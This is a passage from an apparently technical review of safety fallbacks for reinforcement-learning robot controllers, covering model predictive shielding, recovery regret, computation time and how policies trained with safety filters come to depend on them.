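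Some goals have no best rule. Miller and colleagues consider a system that earns rewards under the untrusted controller but must reach a goal state at least once, with no deadline. Any rule that eventually goes to the goal could earn more by going a little later, but a rule that never goes fails the requirement. A deadline solves this problem by setting a last moment at which the system can leave for the goal.

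### Backups that plan for the task

A designer can reduce the performance lost in each takeover without changing the switching rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, in which the backup usually brings the robot to a safe stop. If an obstacle blocks the route, the robot brakes, the learned policy tries the same route again, and the robot brakes again.

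*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting loss *recovery regret*. For each state in which the backup acts, this is the best reward achievable from that state minus the best achievable if the backup acts first. Suppose the robot could reach the desk in 20 seconds by steering around a cart, but would need 26 seconds if the backup first braked to a halt. If each second reduces the reward by one unit, the regret in that state is 6.

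Their method keeps the same safety check. When the check rejects the learned policy's action, a planner looks for a better response than the ordinary backup's:

1. The planner searches for a short sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states.
2. Among these sequences, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward. To look beyond the end of the sequence, it uses the learned policy's own estimate of future reward.
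3. The machine carries out the first action and repeats the check. If the planner finds no sequence, the ordinary backup acts.

The learned estimate affects only the choice among recoverable sequences, so an error in it can waste time but can't make the machine unsafe. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, with enough search, recovery regret shrinks exponentially as the planner looks more steps ahead.

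In simulations with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per run with the planner and 90 times without it, a 76% reduction. (These averages come from the paper's results table; its text gives 24.7 and 124.1.) Banerjee and colleagues report a 29% gain in reward. In the hardest tasks, robots had to pass through gaps in two rotating walls. The ordinary backup kept pushing robots out of the first gap, and most never got through. Robots with the planner learned to pass both walls.

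The planner takes about 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervenes. The warehouse robot travels 0.8 m in that time at 2 m/s, so a real system would need the ordinary backup to act while the planner is searching. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to reduce the delay considerably. Their method also requires an exact model in which each action has only one outcome, and a robot handling cloth or driving among people does not have such a model.

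### The cost of computation

Other designs do most of their calculations before deployment. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the decision logic for the parcel robot takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than 10% of the time between control commands. Engineers have to plan for the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average, because a late switch can cause a crash.

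A fallback that takes more computation is not necessarily better. In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, the Simplex fallback that ignored the mission took about 12 milliseconds per step. The predictive monitor that raised the success rate took 0.08 milliseconds, even though it checked both driving safety and the mission. The driving simulator was simplified, so the absolute times would be different in a real car.

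### Policies that come to depend on the fallback

Engineers often keep a fallback active while they train a policy, so that the machine doesn't damage itself by trial and error. The policy may then learn to rely on the fallback. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, and tested each with the fallback on and off. Some policies became dependent and others did not, partly because of the random numbers used in training.

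The next table shows average docking success rates for one training algorithm and one type of fallback, which predicted the backup controller's path. In half of the cases, the policy received a small penalty whenever the fallback intervened.

| Docking task | Penalty in training | Success with fallback on | Success with fallback off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
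| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Success rates can also fail to show that a policy depends on its fallback. In two-dimensional runs with another type of fallback, which used a boundary calculated in advance, the policies trained without a penalty succeeded 85% of the time with the fallback on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a safety limit, such as the maximum speed near the other spacecraft, in 155 of the 230 steps of an average run. The policies trained with a penalty did so in about 1 step out of 700.

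The penalty raised utilisation too, from 31% to 99.8% of steps, but it also lengthened the average run from 349 steps to 710. The policies without a penalty seem to have flown as fast as the fallback allowed, while the others learned to slow down by themselves. A designer who cares only about docking time would do better with the policy that depends on the fallback, as long as the fallback never failed.

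The fallback can make dangerous commands look good during training. Suppose a policy commands full speed towards a wall and the fallback changes the command to a gentle turn. The robot gets past the wall, and the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to the full-speed command. The robot also never comes close to a collision, so the policy has no experience of the states where it most needs to act correctly.

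In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained policies for teams of robots with a *safety filter*, which changes each command as little as possible to prevent a collision, and then removed the filter. In the hardest setting, with three robots and four obstacles, a policy trained with a standard algorithm had a collision in 98.3% of runs without the filter.

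They then changed the training in two ways. The policy learned only from the commands the robots had actually carried out, and it learned to copy the filter's commands in artificially created near-collisions. With local sensors and no filter, the new policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated runs. The copying mattered more. Without it, robots in teams of 16 collided in every run, compared with 7% of runs when training included both changes.

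Gadipudi and colleagues had a good reason to remove the filter. It needs every robot's position and proposed command, and for 20 robots it takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. Each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds, however large the team is. But a true collision rate of about one in 600 runs could still produce 1,800 runs without a collision, so the results don't justify removing the filter for robots that work near people.

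*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says engineers may discard a shield once the policy has learned its task, but recommends keeping it if the policy has no safety guarantee. The results of Hamilton and Gadipudi are strong reasons to run a separate test before discarding the shield.

A policy can depend on its fallback without losing performance, as long as the fallback stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy experiences the consequences of each intervention and learns to avoid unnecessary ones. Replacing the filter after training would lose this benefit, because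 the policy has adapted to the old one.

These results assume that the filter works. A policy that uses its fallback in most steps is much more vulnerable to a delayed backup controller or a blinded sensor than one that needs it once per run. Engineers can measure this vulnerability by switching the fallback off in simulation and counting both violations and successes.
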